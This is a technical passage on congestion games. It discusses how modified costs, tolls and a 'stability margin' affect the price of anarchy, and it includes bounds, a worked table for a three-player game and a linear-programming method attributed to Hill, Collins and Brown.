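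Modified costs matter more for worst-case players when costs are steep. For quadratic costs, universal modified costs lower these players' price of anarchy from 6 to at most 3.35, and the server example shows that they cannot lower it below 2.83. For cubic costs, they lower it from 20 to between 6.75 and 8.60.

Worst-case players in effect carry out the simplest local search, in which each player moves whenever this reduces the total cost. Under the modified costs, some moves raise the total, but the worst outcome at which the search can stop is less bad than before.

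### Worst-case equilibria rest on ties

In the server example, every job is indifferent between its server in the equilibrium and its server in the optimum. The same is true of the three-player game at 5/2, 5/3 and 2. In *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, Hill, Collins and Brown (2026) proved that whenever a game attains the price of anarchy of its class, every player is indifferent between their equilibrium strategy and their strategy in the optimum. The theorem also covers games with universal tolls.

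Their proof uses the duality theory of linear programming, but a direct argument shows the idea. Take a game with the worst possible ratio and remove every strategy except each player's equilibrium strategy and optimal strategy. Suppose one player strictly prefers the equilibrium strategy to the optimal one. Add to the equilibrium strategy a resource that only this player can use, with a cost smaller than the difference between the two strategies' costs. The player still has no reason to switch, so the equilibrium remains an equilibrium but has a higher social cost, while the optimum's cost is unchanged. The new ratio exceeds the worst possible one, which is a contradiction.

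Hill and colleagues use the stability margin to study equilibria that players prefer more strongly. The margin is the sum of what each player would lose by switching alone to their strategy in the optimum, divided by the social cost of the equilibrium. A margin of zero means that every player is indifferent between their equilibrium strategy and their strategy in the optimum.

Seaton and Brown had already bounded the ratio for a given margin S in games without tolls. If each player switches alone, the players' costs add up to (1 + S)C(s). Smoothness limits this sum to λC(s*) + μC(s), so

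C(s)/C(s*) ≤ λ/(1 − μ + S).

For affine costs, the right side is 5/(2 + 3S). The three-player game attains this bound for every margin between 0 and 1 if we vary the cost of the h resources:

| Cost of each h resource | Stability margin | Ratio to the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × load | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.99 × load | 0.2% | 2.49 |
| 0.8 × load | 4.8% | 2.33 |
| 0.5 × load | 16.7% | 2 |
| 0.2 × load | 44.4% | 1.5 |

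With steeper costs, the λ and μ that give the best bound at S = 0 may be a poor choice at larger margins. For quadratic costs and S = 0.5, the pair that yields the usual bound of 9.58 gives 5.35, while λ = 23/7 and μ = 5/7 give 4.18.

Hill and colleagues' linear program doesn't require choosing such a pair, and it also covers tolls. It sorts resources by who uses them in the equilibrium, the optimum, both or neither. The unknowns are the total weights of the cost functions on each kind of resource. The program sets the equilibrium's social cost to 1 and minimizes the cost of the optimum, while requiring that no player gain by switching and that the players' combined loss from switching be at least S.

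Each player has four possible relations to a resource, so the number of unknowns in the program grows as 4^n for n players. With eight players and cubic costs, the program has about 262,000 unknowns. In that case, the bound fell steadily as the margin rose, without tolls and with each of three kinds of toll. Hill and colleagues have not proved that the program's bounds are exact for positive margins.

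The same reasoning applies to the perceived costs in a random queue if the margin S measures perceived losses. With affine costs, the bound is 5/(3 + 4S) for risk-neutral players and 2/(1 + S) for worst-case players. At a margin of 10 percent, the ratios are at most 1.47 and 1.82, compared with 2.17 in the ordinary game.

Hill and colleagues conclude that worst-case equilibria require fine-tuning and are probably rare, and that players could easily escape them by randomizing among equally good strategies. Their argument is convincing for the exact worst case but less so for ratios just below it. At a ratio of 2.49, every player strictly prefers their current strategy, so small disturbances won't necessarily move them away from the equilibrium.

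The margin does show that a player would lose only 0.01 by leaving such an equilibrium. Both of the others would then gain by following. A planner who knows the optimum could start the process by paying one player slightly more than 0.01 to switch. If drivers would instead lose 20 percent on average by switching alone to their optimal routes, the ratio is at most 1.92 with affine costs, so a measured margin can give a tighter bound for a particular network than the worst case for its class.
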